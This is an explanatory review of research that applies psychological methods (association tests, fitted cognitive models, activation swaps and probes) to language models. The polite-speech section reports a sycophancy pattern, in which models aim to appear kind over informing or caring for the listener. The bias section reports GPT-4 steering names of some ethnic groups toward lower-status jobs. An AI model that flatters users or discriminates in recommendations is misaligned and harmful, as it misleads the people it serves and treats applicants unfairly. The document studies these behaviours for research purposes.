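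If a model's word associations revealed an attitude, they should predict what it does in other tasks, but the evidence that they do is mixed. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, each one-point increase in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But it made the decision just after writing its associations, and the decision used similar words, so the model may only have been staying consistent with its own text.

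The two tests matched less well when the researchers ran them separately. Larger models had stronger word associations but did not make more biased decisions. The association test found no bias against Asian or Hispanic names, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed GPT-4's tendency to recommend applicants with such names for lower-status jobs.

Apsel and Jones tested the statistical explanation more directly. They predicted that written reasoning would reduce bias if it makes a model rely less on learned associations, as it seemed to with the letter strings. Bias did fall in some models. The average score fell from 0.41 to 0.13 when they replaced OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its reasoning model o3, and from 0.59 to 0.18 when they switched on reasoning in Claude Opus 4.1. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

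They then repeated the test with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words. "Cause" often comes before words like "damage", and "restore" before words like "peace". The models associated "restore" with positive words and "cause" with negative ones, and reasoning did not weaken this. Reasoning therefore does not suppress learned associations in general. It probably lets a model recognise a stereotype and apply what post-training taught it, and developers had no reason to teach it anything about "cause" and "restore".

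These results fit the statistical explanation of where the associations come from. The same model gives stereotyped pairings in one setting and avoids them in another, and both behaviours follow from its training, so it is hard to treat either as the model's real opinion. Having learned a stereotype is also different from endorsing it. Bai and colleagues do not want these associations removed entirely, because a model has to have learned a stereotype to recognise it.

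Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that, besides any biases they learn from text, models can form new ones while making decisions. If an agent hires one worker from an unfamiliar group, happens to get a poor result and never tries that group again, it will not find out that the result was bad luck. A word-association test given beforehand could not detect such a bias, because the bias would not exist yet.

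## Formal cognitive models fitted to an AI system's choices

Similarity ratings and word associations can show what a system connects, but not how it weighs conflicting aims. Psychologists study such trade-offs with cognitive models, which describe in equations or code how an agent turns inputs into choices. A cognitive model has a few parameters that researchers estimate from data. Unlike a single weight in a neural network, each parameter is supposed to represent something specific, such as how much the agent cares about another person's feelings.

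### How to fit a cognitive model

The first step is to write down how the agent chooses. Many cognitive models give each option a utility *U*, which measures how well the option serves the agent's goals, and make the probability of choosing that option proportional to e^(α*U*). The parameter α sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. If two options have utilities of 1 and 2, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time at α = 0, 73% at α = 1 and 95% at α = 3.

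The second step is to find the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a system made ten choices. If one set of values gives each choice a probability of 0.8, the likelihood of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If another set gives each a probability of 0.5, the likelihood is about 0.001, so the first set fits much better.

A cognitive model with enough parameters can fit almost any choices, including their accidents. Researchers therefore test its predictions on held-out data, meaning choices they did not use for the fitting. They also compare it with rivals, often with a penalty for complexity. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

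BIC = *k* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of choices and *L* the likelihood, and a lower score is better. With 100 choices, an extra parameter adds 4.6 to the score, so it is worth including only if it makes the full set of choices at least ten times as probable.

The cognitive model that wins such a comparison is only the best of the candidates, and all of them may be bad. Researchers can check this by simulating choices from the fitted model and comparing them with the AI system's. Another check, parameter recovery, simulates choices using known parameter values and then fits the model to those choices. If the fit does not recover those values, the estimates for a real system are unreliable too.

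AI systems are convenient subjects for cognitive modeling. In a talk included in MathPsych's *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Joachim Vandekerckhove and Clintin Davis-Stober call for an "AI psychometrics" based on cognitive models, partly because generative AI models can output a probability for every possible response.

### A cognitive model of polite speech

Suppose a friend has baked a bad cake and asks what you think of it. You may want to tell the truth, to make your friend feel good, and to come across as well-meaning. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how language models balance these aims. They used a cognitive model that Erica Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain polite speech in people.

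Its simplest part is a listener who takes every phrase literally. A first speaker chooses a phrase *u* to describe something that deserves *s* stars, with this listener in mind:

P(*u* | *s*, φ) ∝ exp(α × [φ × log P(*s* | *u*) + (1 − φ) × E(*s* | *u*)])

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true number of stars after hearing the phrase, so its logarithm measures how informative the phrase is. E(*s* | *u*) is the number of stars the listener expects, which measures how pleasing the phrase is. The parameter φ sets the balance between the two goals, from only pleasing the listener at φ = 0 to only informing them at φ = 1.

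A more sophisticated listener knows that speakers make this trade-off. From a phrase, this listener infers both how good the cake was and what φ the speaker probably has. The full cognitive model describes a second speaker, who anticipates those inferences:

P(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [ω₁ × informing + ω₂ × pleasing + ω₃ × appearing])

- Informing is the logarithm of the probability that the sophisticated listener gives to the true number of stars.
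- Pleasing is the number of stars that this listener expects.
- Appearing is the logarithm of the probability that this listener gives to the φ that the speaker wants to convey.

In the second equation, φ therefore describes the impression the speaker wants to give. A speaker might want to seem kind (a low φ) and give that impression great weight (a high ω₃), but give little weight to the listener's actual feelings (a low ω₂).

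### Why one choice rate is not enough

The first equation is easy to work through by hand. Suppose cakes deserve 1, 3 or 5 stars equally often, and this one deserves 1. The speaker can say "terrible", which is true only of 1-star cakes, or "not amazing", which is true of 1-star and 3-star cakes.

| | "Terrible" | "Not amazing" |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's probability for 1 star | 1 | ½ |
| Its logarithm | 0 | −0.69 |
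| Stars the listener expects | 1 | 2 |
| Utility if φ = 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Utility if φ = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

With α = 1, a speaker with φ = 0.8 says "terrible" 59% of the time, and a kinder one with φ = 0.4 says it 42% of the time.

A researcher works in the other direction, from choices to parameters. If a language model picks "terrible" 42% of the time, its φ is about 0.4 if α = 1. But if α = 2 and φ ≈ 0.495, the utilities are about 0.51 and 0.67, and doubling the difference between them also gives 42%. The utility of "terrible" exceeds that of "not amazing" by 1.69φ − 1, so every pair of values for which α × (1.69φ − 1) is about −0.32 fits equally well. The language model could be fairly kind and rather erratic, or more honest and more consistent. Repeating the same question would measure the 42% more precisely, but it would not distinguish between these possibilities.

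This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data can distinguish one explanation, or one set of parameter values, from its rivals. A different question would solve it here. Suppose the cake deserves 5 stars and the speaker can say "amazing", which is true only of 5, or "not terrible", which is true of 3 and 5. "Amazing" is now both more informative and more pleasing, so the choice depends mostly on consistency. The speaker says "amazing" 71% of the time with α = 1 and φ = 0.4, and about 85% of the time with α = 2 and φ ≈ 0.495.

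Murthy and colleagues used eight phrases and a scale of five star ratings, which give many such contrasts. They also asked each language model which phrases were true of which ratings, instead of assuming that it understood "not amazing" as people do. However, the full equation has more parameters to estimate than the small example, and they warn that its complexity could make robust estimates difficult.

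### What the polite-speech model found

The test used 13 short stories in which someone asks for an opinion on a creation such as a cake, a poem or a presentation. Murthy and colleagues told the language model how many stars the speaker would really give and asked it to pick one of eight phrases, made up of four descriptive words and their negations. They shuffled the phrases for every question and varied whether the question was about a character in the story, the user or the language model itself.

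The human baseline came from the original study, in which Yoon and colleagues asked participants to be informative, kind, or both. Those trying to be both often described a bad creation indirectly, for example by calling it "not amazing". This spared the listener's feelings while still conveying that something was wrong.

| Goal given to people | φ they conveyed | Weight on appearance (ω₃) |
|---|---|---|
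| Be informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Murthy and colleagues fitted the same equations to two sets of language models. The first set came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included versions with no reasoning, low reasoning effort and medium reasoning effort. When given no instructions about goals, the reasoning versions conveyed a greater concern for informing than the versions without reasoning, with φ higher by 0.23 at low effort and 0.21 at medium effort. The weight on informing also rose in the Anthropic and OpenAI families, but not significantly in Google's.

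It is less certain that reasoning caused this, because the versions without reasoning were different models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, and ChatGPT-4o in place of o4-mini. φ did not differ significantly between low and medium effort, which used the same model. The use of reasoning may matter but not the amount, or the newer models may have been blunter regardless of reasoning.

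The effects of goal prompts are easier to interpret because only the prompt changed. Telling the language models to be informative raised φ and the weight on informing. Telling them to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the weight on appearance, and asking for both goals gave a φ in between. In the original study, the same instructions shifted people's parameters much less. Across the three goals, the models' weight on informing followed the human pattern closely, but their weights on pleasing and appearance did not.

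Murthy and colleagues also proposed a signature for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic speaker should have a low φ and a high weight on appearance, but low weights on informing and pleasing. Such a speaker tries to look kind without caring much about the listener. All three model families showed this pattern when the prompt told them to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, and the pattern became much stronger when reasoning effort rose from none to low.

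This is a promising use of the method, because counting flattering answers could not distinguish a goal of pleasing others from a goal of seeming pleasant. But the prompt had practically requested flattery. The evidence would be more convincing if the signature also appeared in language models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which Murthy and colleagues suggest testing next, and was absent in models that are merely tactful.

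The researchers used the second set of language models to trace how these weights change in post-training. They started with two open models that already followed instructions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each separately on two collections of preferences between answers. UltraFeedback emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. They used two training methods, one that learns directly from the preferences and one that uses scores from a reward model, which made eight combinations of model, data and method. They then fitted the cognitive model to versions saved at regular intervals during training.

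The largest shifts came in the first quarter of this preference training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing and HH-RLHF to more weight on pleasing, as one would expect from their contents. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the preferences or the method. Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did throughout, and training on the same preferences did not make the two converge. This agrees with the finding that reward models inherit biases from the models they are built on. A developer who wants a different balance may therefore have to choose a different starting model. However, each run made only one pass through the preferences, and longer training might have brought the two models closer.

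On held-out answers from the first set of language models, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters chosen at random. Beating random parameters is a weak test. It confirms that the estimates carry information, but a cognitive model with different goals might have predicted the answers just as well. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people have in conversation may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

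### Letting a search write the cognitive model

One way around this problem is to infer the equations from the data. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but to win consistently, a player has to find patterns in the opponent's moves.

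The human data came from an earlier study in which 411 people made about 129,000 choices against 15 bots, in games of 300 rounds. Seven bots mostly followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever would beat their own last move. The other eight detected patterns in the player's moves and chose moves to counter them. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

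They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Here the program was the cognitive model, and the first version gave each move the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed changes, the system fitted each new program's parameters to the recorded games, and the better programs were used to generate further changes.

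A search that rewarded only accurate predictions would probably have produced long, unreadable programs, so AlphaEvolve also scored simplicity. It used a measure from software engineering that estimates how hard code is to understand, based on its operations and variables. For each player, Wang and colleagues kept the programs that no other program beat on both accuracy and simplicity. They then chose the simplest of these whose average likelihood per choice was within 0.005 of the best. For example, if the best program scored 0.500, they would choose a much simpler one that scored 0.497.

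The researchers used half of the games to search for programs and the other half to evaluate them. In the evaluation games, the best programs predicted every player's moves better than an established model from behavioural game theory, which the researchers had extended to take the last two rounds into account. The programs also did about as well as a recurrent neural network on the data from people and GPT OSS 120B, and better on the other three. The network is a much stronger baseline than random parameters because it can learn almost any pattern, though it is hard to interpret.

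### How people and language models track an opponent

All the chosen programs had two parts. One learned how well each move had worked, and the other predicted the opponent's next move. The programs differed mainly in how much the second part recorded.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often each move occurs | 3 |
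| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each other move | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

A bot that usually goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock plays all three equally often, so counting each move doesn't reveal the pattern. Nine counts, one for each pair of consecutive moves by the bot, soon show that paper nearly always follows rock. The first part of the program for people can also learn from experience that scissors tends to win after the bot has played rock, but it needs more rounds because it stores a separate value for each combination of the two players' last moves.

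This matches the game results. Gemini and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall, mostly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed bots. GPT OSS 120B got worse as games went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history well. Wang and colleagues conclude that frontier models track their opponents in more detail than people do.

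They treat the programs as hypotheses about mechanism that predict the data well, and do not claim that Gemini contains a table of nine counts.

Even as a description of behaviour, the conclusion may be incomplete. Unlike the program for people, the programs for all four language models also update the value of moves the player did not make, by working out what those moves would have earned. This could also speed up learning and so explain part of the advantage, but it can't be sufficient by itself, since GPT OSS 120B's program has the same feature.

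The language models also had the complete game history in their prompt, while people had to remember it. Each language model's program describes one system, whereas the human program describes the average of 411 people. If some people tracked sequences and others did not, a single simple program might have been the best compromise. Wang and colleagues note that expert players would probably use more sophisticated methods than the average person.

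It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the search itself. Wang and colleagues found that most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained some prediction of the opponent, and nearly all learned values from rewards, which they take as evidence that both parts matter. However, their check did not cover how much each program recorded about the opponent, and the main conclusion depends on this. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model searching for cognitive models brings strong expectations from its training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash was presumably trained on a lot of text about learning from rewards, so it might propose that idea for almost any player.

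### When the best-fitting model does not behave like the system

A more traditional study of similar games reached a different conclusion about one of OpenAI's models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared cognitive models that psychologists and economists had written by hand, to find out how many steps ahead a player reasons about an opponent.

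In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. An employee who learns only from rewards ignores the employer's thinking. With one step of reasoning, the employee estimates how often the employer inspects. With a second step, called influence play, the employee also considers that shirking now will make the employer more suspicious later. Influence play was the cognitive model that best fit the choices of both people and GPT-5, while learning from rewards best fit those of GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model.

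Sohail and colleagues then used the winning cognitive models to simulate play of the game. The table shows how often each player and its simulated counterpart chose to work.

| Player | Best-fitting cognitive model | Worked, observed | Worked, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Learning from rewards | 5% | 59% |
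| DeepSeek | Learning from rewards | 1% | 66% |

The last two rows show why a model comparison is not enough. DeepSeek shirked on almost every round. When predicting DeepSeek's next move, the cognitive model could use DeepSeek's actual previous moves, so its errors never accumulated. In the simulation, the model had only its own moves to learn from and drifted towards working. It had come first in the comparison because the other models' predictions were worse. Even the simulation of GPT-5 was only partly successful, switching between working and shirking on 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself.

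GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek earned more when the prompt asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing. The best-fitting cognitive models now tracked the employer and mostly reproduced how the two language models played. So a small change in the prompt can change which cognitive model best fits the same language model.

Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors, with bots that reasoned zero, one or two steps about the player. GPT-5 did better against the more sophisticated bots, while people did slightly worse. A cognitive model with several layers of reasoning about the opponent fitted GPT-5 best. By contrast, none of the programs that Wang and colleagues chose, including the one for GPT-5.1, allowed for an opponent who was modelling the player in return.

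The two results need not conflict. Reasoning about an opponent's reasoning was essential against some of the bots in one study, while nearly half of the bots in the other followed fixed rules. The studies also tested different versions of the language models, and GPT-5 saw only the last ten rounds. The candidate cognitive models differed too. Sohail and colleagues started from theories about layers of reasoning, while AlphaEvolve started from a blank program and rewarded simplicity. Fitting both sets of cognitive models to both sets of games would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of candidates.

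### Parameters that the data cannot pin down

Identifiability can also depend on how the system behaves. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played a game with four buttons. One button lit up red 90% of the time, and the others did so 50% of the time. The player pressed buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then had to say which one was different.

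In Guiomar and colleagues' cognitive model, one parameter describes memory. It is zero for a player who weighs all the evidence equally, positive for one who forgets early evidence, and negative for one who gives early evidence extra weight. Another parameter, κ, sets how strongly the remembered evidence affects the final answer. If κ is zero, the player ignores the evidence when answering, so the memory parameter has no effect on the answers. Guiomar and colleagues could generally recover the parameters well from simulated data, but they warn against interpreting the memory parameter of players who choose almost at random.

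The fitted values are informative for players who use the evidence. More reasoning brought the language models' memory closer to perfect and made their final answers depend more on the evidence, but it improved their choice of buttons much less. Compared with an ideal player, language models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 percentage points of accuracy through poor button choices and 2.9 through poor conclusions. People lost a similar total, with 1.5 points from poor button choices and 5.8 from poor conclusions.

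An automated search can also select a program whose parameters cannot be estimated reliably from the data. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) adds two safeguards to such a search, called DisCo, and tests it on data from people. A "Validator" rejects programs that break the logic of the task, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict. If parameter estimates rise and fall together, or hardly vary between people, a "Cleaner" prompts a language model to simplify the program.

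The first safeguard mattered a great deal. On the two-step planning task, DisCo's average BIC was 221 when the search started from a simple model of habit. Without either safeguard, the average fell to 158, an apparently large improvement, but the results varied widely between runs and some of the programs were invalid. When Kwon and colleagues ran an earlier search method, GeCCo, on three tasks, it ended with a valid program in only three of five runs on each. Some of the invalid programs had used the answers, and some had calculated the likelihood incorrectly.

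The Cleaner may be harder to transfer to AI. It relies on differences between participants, and Sohail and colleagues found that copies of the same language model with the same prompt barely differ. The Cleaner would flag a parameter for removal if it had the same value in every copy, even if it were essential to how the language model chooses. Researchers would have to create variation, for example by using many different language models or prompts.

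Neither safeguard helps researchers choose between two sound programs that explain the same behaviour differently. In one task, people had to notice when the most rewarding of three options changed. The standard explanation for why some people adapt faster is that they learn differently from good and bad outcomes. DisCo found a program in which people instead gradually forget the value of options they have not chosen, and it predicted their choices better. Researchers can test the two explanations against each other, because if people forget, they should be slower to return to an option the longer they have ignored it.

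Other kinds of data can help when choices are not enough. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of what people said while choosing between gambles to an automated search for cognitive models. The resulting models predicted held-out choices better than models found using choices alone, and for 69.4% of participants they belonged to a different class. The shift was mostly from models that compare the gambles directly to models that combine each gamble's features into a single value.

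A reasoning model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, and Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method does not depend on such reasoning. Jagadish and colleagues suggest brain recordings as another way to decide between programs that make the same choices. Each program implies that certain quantities, such as the expected value of an option, change from moment to moment, and only some of these may match brain activity. For a language model with public weights, researchers could use activations in place of brain recordings.

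## Measurements and interventions inside the network

Researchers who have a network's weights can record its activations, change them, and see how the changes affect its answer.

### Turning a hypothesis into a swap

A theory of how a system solves a problem usually implies that the system keeps track of certain information along the way. For example, a child who adds 36 and 59 by the school method has to remember to carry the 1. If a neural network uses the same method, some of its activations should represent the carry, and changing them should change the answer in a way we can predict.

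Suppose a researcher suspects this of a small network that adds two-digit numbers. She runs it on thousands of sums and finds a group of activations from which she can tell whether there was a carry. She then runs 12 + 41, which has no carry, and saves those activations. Next she runs 36 + 59 and replaces the new activations with the saved ones. The network's answer should depend on what these activations represent.

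| What the swapped activations represent | New answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 95 |
| The whole answer | 53 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 55 |
| The carry | 85 |

If the activations represent the carry, the network should now answer 85, because the units digit is still 5 but the tens digit is 3 + 5 with no carry added. This answer is wrong for both sums, so the network can't have copied it from either. A single such answer might be chance, so the researcher would repeat the swap with many pairs of sums and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

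This is a causal intervention, which means changing part of a system's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Someone who could only type in sums might also suspect a carry if the network occasionally answered 85, but they would have to wait for that mistake, and it could have other causes. The swap produces the mistake on demand. But the swap requires access to the network's internals, which outsiders lack for many leading models.

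### Why reading a variable out is not enough

To find the carry, the researcher would probably train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. If the probe accurately predicts the carry for sums it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the carry.

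The network may still not use this information, and it may not even have computed the carry. The activations might only represent the digits 6 and 9, and a probe with several layers of its own could learn to add them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give an extreme example. Some developers build captioning systems by training a language model on the output of an image network whose weights they leave fixed. One could call the language model a probe, but its fluent captions don't show that the image network can write. Linear probes are less able to compute the answer themselves, but they miss anything that a network stores in a more complicated form.

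A probe can also pick up quirks of the examples used to train it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotional state inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their probe chose among 15 emotions and was right 76% of the time about characters who were hiding what they felt, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little to do with emotion. They concluded that it had probably not found a general representation of emotional state.

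### Rules that apply to any word

Psychologists have long debated whether people reason with symbols that can stand for anything, like the letters in algebra. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old babies could learn patterns such as ABA or ABB from made-up words and recognise the same patterns in new words. The researchers took this as evidence that babies use symbols, since the babies could not have relied on associations between particular sounds.

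Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of problem to the open model Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, all made of random words. After "cat dog cat" and "pen sun pen", for example, the model should complete "box tree" with "box". It was right 95% of the time.

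Attention heads are the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers hypothesized that heads in the model's early layers give each word a role, A or B, according to which other words it matches. Heads in the middle layers would then predict the role of the missing word, and heads in the late layers would look up which word has that role.

To test this, the researchers needed prompts in which the same word had different roles. In "cat dog cat" the last word has the role A, while in "dog cat cat" it has the role B. If the first prompt ends with the incomplete example "box tree" and the second with "tree box", the right answer to both is "box". But if they move only the role from the second prompt into the first, the model should output "tree", which is wrong for both prompts, like 85 in the addition example. They measured how far each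 swap shifted the output towards the predicted word. The heads with the largest effects were at the expected words and in the expected order of layers.

As Yang and colleagues removed more of the heads that had scored highest in the swaps, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove nearly all of the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers to have the same effect. The model therefore needs the high-scoring heads, at least for this task. The swaps and removals each used only 20 prompts, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how reliably the model uses it.

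The symbols were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the early and middle heads mostly reflected roles, but still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. They did not test this, but one could measure whether the effect is larger in models whose symbols carry more information about the particular words.

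### The same score from different mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted one average and added the other while a network processed an example. The flip rate was how often the network then gave the answer the opposite rule required.

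When any word could take either role during training, the flip rate was 98%. The researchers then restricted more and more words to a single role, so that a network could learn which words were As and which were Bs without learning the relation between them. When every word was restricted, the flip rate was close to zero. Yet all the networks scored nearly 100% on new examples of the kind they had trained on.

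An ordinary test would therefore have missed the difference. A better-designed test could sometimes find it. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks trained with a small vocabulary and fully restricted roles failed, but networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed whatever the restriction. Someone also has to think of such a test first. The flip rate can show a difference in mechanism that a behavioural test has not yet exposed.

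A high flip rate is less informative about the mechanism. Li and Webb also trained a plain network with no attention heads that reached a flip rate of 100%, but they do not know how it represents and applies the roles. Even their transformers only partly reproduced the mechanism in Llama. These models developed heads that assign roles, but then applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidate words until the right one was in position for output.

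### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models answer false-belief tests from child psychology by reasoning about what other people think or by relying on superficial patterns. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens inside three open models when they answer such questions correctly. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B, but the results below are for Llama 3 70B.

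Each story has two characters who fill containers with different drinks. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see the other. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. It uses the numbers for Carla and the cup to find the number of the right drink, and only then looks back at the story to fetch the drink's name. They call this a lookback. In programming terms, it is a pointer, which stores the location of a piece of data instead of the data itself.

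For the swap, the researchers used a second story that reversed the order and changed the drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The right answer about Carla's cup is "tea", the first drink. The researchers took the activations at the last token of this prompt and put them into the model's run on the original story. If these activations represent the name of the drink, the model should answer "tea". If they represent "the first drink", it should answer "beer", because beer comes first in the original story.

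Both happened, but in different layers. Swaps between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore retrieves the name of the drink somewhere between layers 52 and 56. A behavioural experiment probably could not establish this, because the model answers "coffee" to the original question wherever the retrieval happens.

The researchers also studied stories that state whether one character can see the other. They took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and replaced activations with those from a version in which he can. Replacing them at the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Replacing them at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In between, neither replacement was enough on its own. Prakash and colleagues suspected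 that the model was matching a pointer in one place with an address in the other, so changing only one broke the match. When they changed both together, the answer changed as predicted.

The task here comes from psychology, but the explanation of how the model solves it does not. The mechanism solves a version of the binding problem, which also causes trouble for vision-language models, and it could equally keep track of which drawer contains which tool. So the results explain how the model answers these questions, but they don't show whether it has a concept of belief. The main experiments used short stories built from a template, though the researchers also found signs of the same mechanism in a separate collection of stories. The main experiments included only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they can't explain its mistakes.

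### Prediction errors

Theories of animal learning made a more specific prediction. In temporal-difference learning, an agent keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action, it computes an error:

δ = *r* + γ × *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(action just taken)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. Suppose it expected 2 points from going left. It gets no immediate reward but reaches a state with an action worth 5 points. If γ is 0.9, the error δ is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so going left was better than expected. An agent with γ = 0 ignores future rewards, so it would get an error of −2 and learn to avoid going left. Neuroscientists have found signals like δ in the dopamine systems of several species.

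*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same signal in Llama 3 70B. Llama played a simplified two-step task, choosing left or right twice and receiving a reward only after the second choice. The researchers first fitted cognitive models to its choices. Temporal-difference learning fitted better (negative log-likelihood 2,729) than the short-sighted version (2,864) or an agent that repeats its earlier choices (5,745).

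Llama represents each token in each layer with 8,192 numbers, and a single concept is usually spread over many of them, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted learner's errors. It also rose sharply when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like temporal-difference learning.

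A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked the best match from a large number of features. The feature might also have represented surprise in general. To address this possibility, another experiment had Llama read a long sequence of places visited on a random walk through a map, with no rewards, and predict the next place. Temporal-difference learning can also learn such a map, by estimating how often each place will come up in future. The algorithm's errors had a correlation of up to 0.60 with a feature in Llama, compared with 0.18 for a simple measure of how improbable each step was.

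When the researchers switched that feature off, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. This drop is larger than it seems, because most places had four neighbours and each step of the walk went to one of them at random, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time.

Still, setting a feature to zero is a less specific test than a swap. The expected result is only that the model does worse, which many kinds of damage can cause. As a control, Demircan and colleagues switched off the features least correlated with the error in two of their tasks, and this made little difference. But a feature may have a low correlation because it is hardly ever active, in which case switching it off would have little effect anyway. A better control would be a feature that is unrelated to the error but as active as the one being tested. Inserting a particular error and predicting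 which choice Llama makes next would be more convincing still.

### Emotions and the theory of envy

Several groups have reported finding representations of emotions in a model's activations. They usually represent an emotion as a direction, which is a list of numbers. Researchers can then steer the model by adding the direction to its activations to strengthen the emotion, or subtracting it to weaken the emotion. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objects that the texts in these studies name the emotions, so a supposed representation of grief may only detect the word "devastated".

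In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) began with a psychological theory of envy, which they also call jealousy. According to the theory, seeing someone else do better triggers envy, which is stronger if the skill matters to one's self-image. In one study they cite, participants' envy ratings rose from 1.0 to 2.1 when a rival was superior in a field the participants did not care about, and to 4.0 when it was a field they did care about.

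Shou and Guan had Gemini write 200 pairs of short scenes for each of the two factors. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as the direction for the other person's superiority. They found a direction for personal relevance in the same way, then removed from each direction whatever it shared with the others.

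They then steered eight open models while the models rated the envy in new stories that contained no explicit emotional cues. Adding either direction raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them. A third direction, for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, made little difference. This is a good control because it rules out the possibility that steering in any direction with the same strength would change the ratings.

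The results support the theory's choice of factors better than its account of how they combine. In the theory, relevance multiplies the envy that superiority has already triggered, but the equation that Shou and Guan fitted to the activations adds the two factors. They report a good fit in all eight models, but this is weak evidence that the models add the factors. Under their scoring rule, a story gets 5 points for envy if both factors are present, 2 for superiority alone and 1 otherwise. This rule is not additive, yet an additive equation explains 79% of the variation in the scores if the four combinations are equally common. Including a term for the combination would have tested the theory more directly. The scores also came from the rule and not from human readers, so matching them does not show that the models match people.

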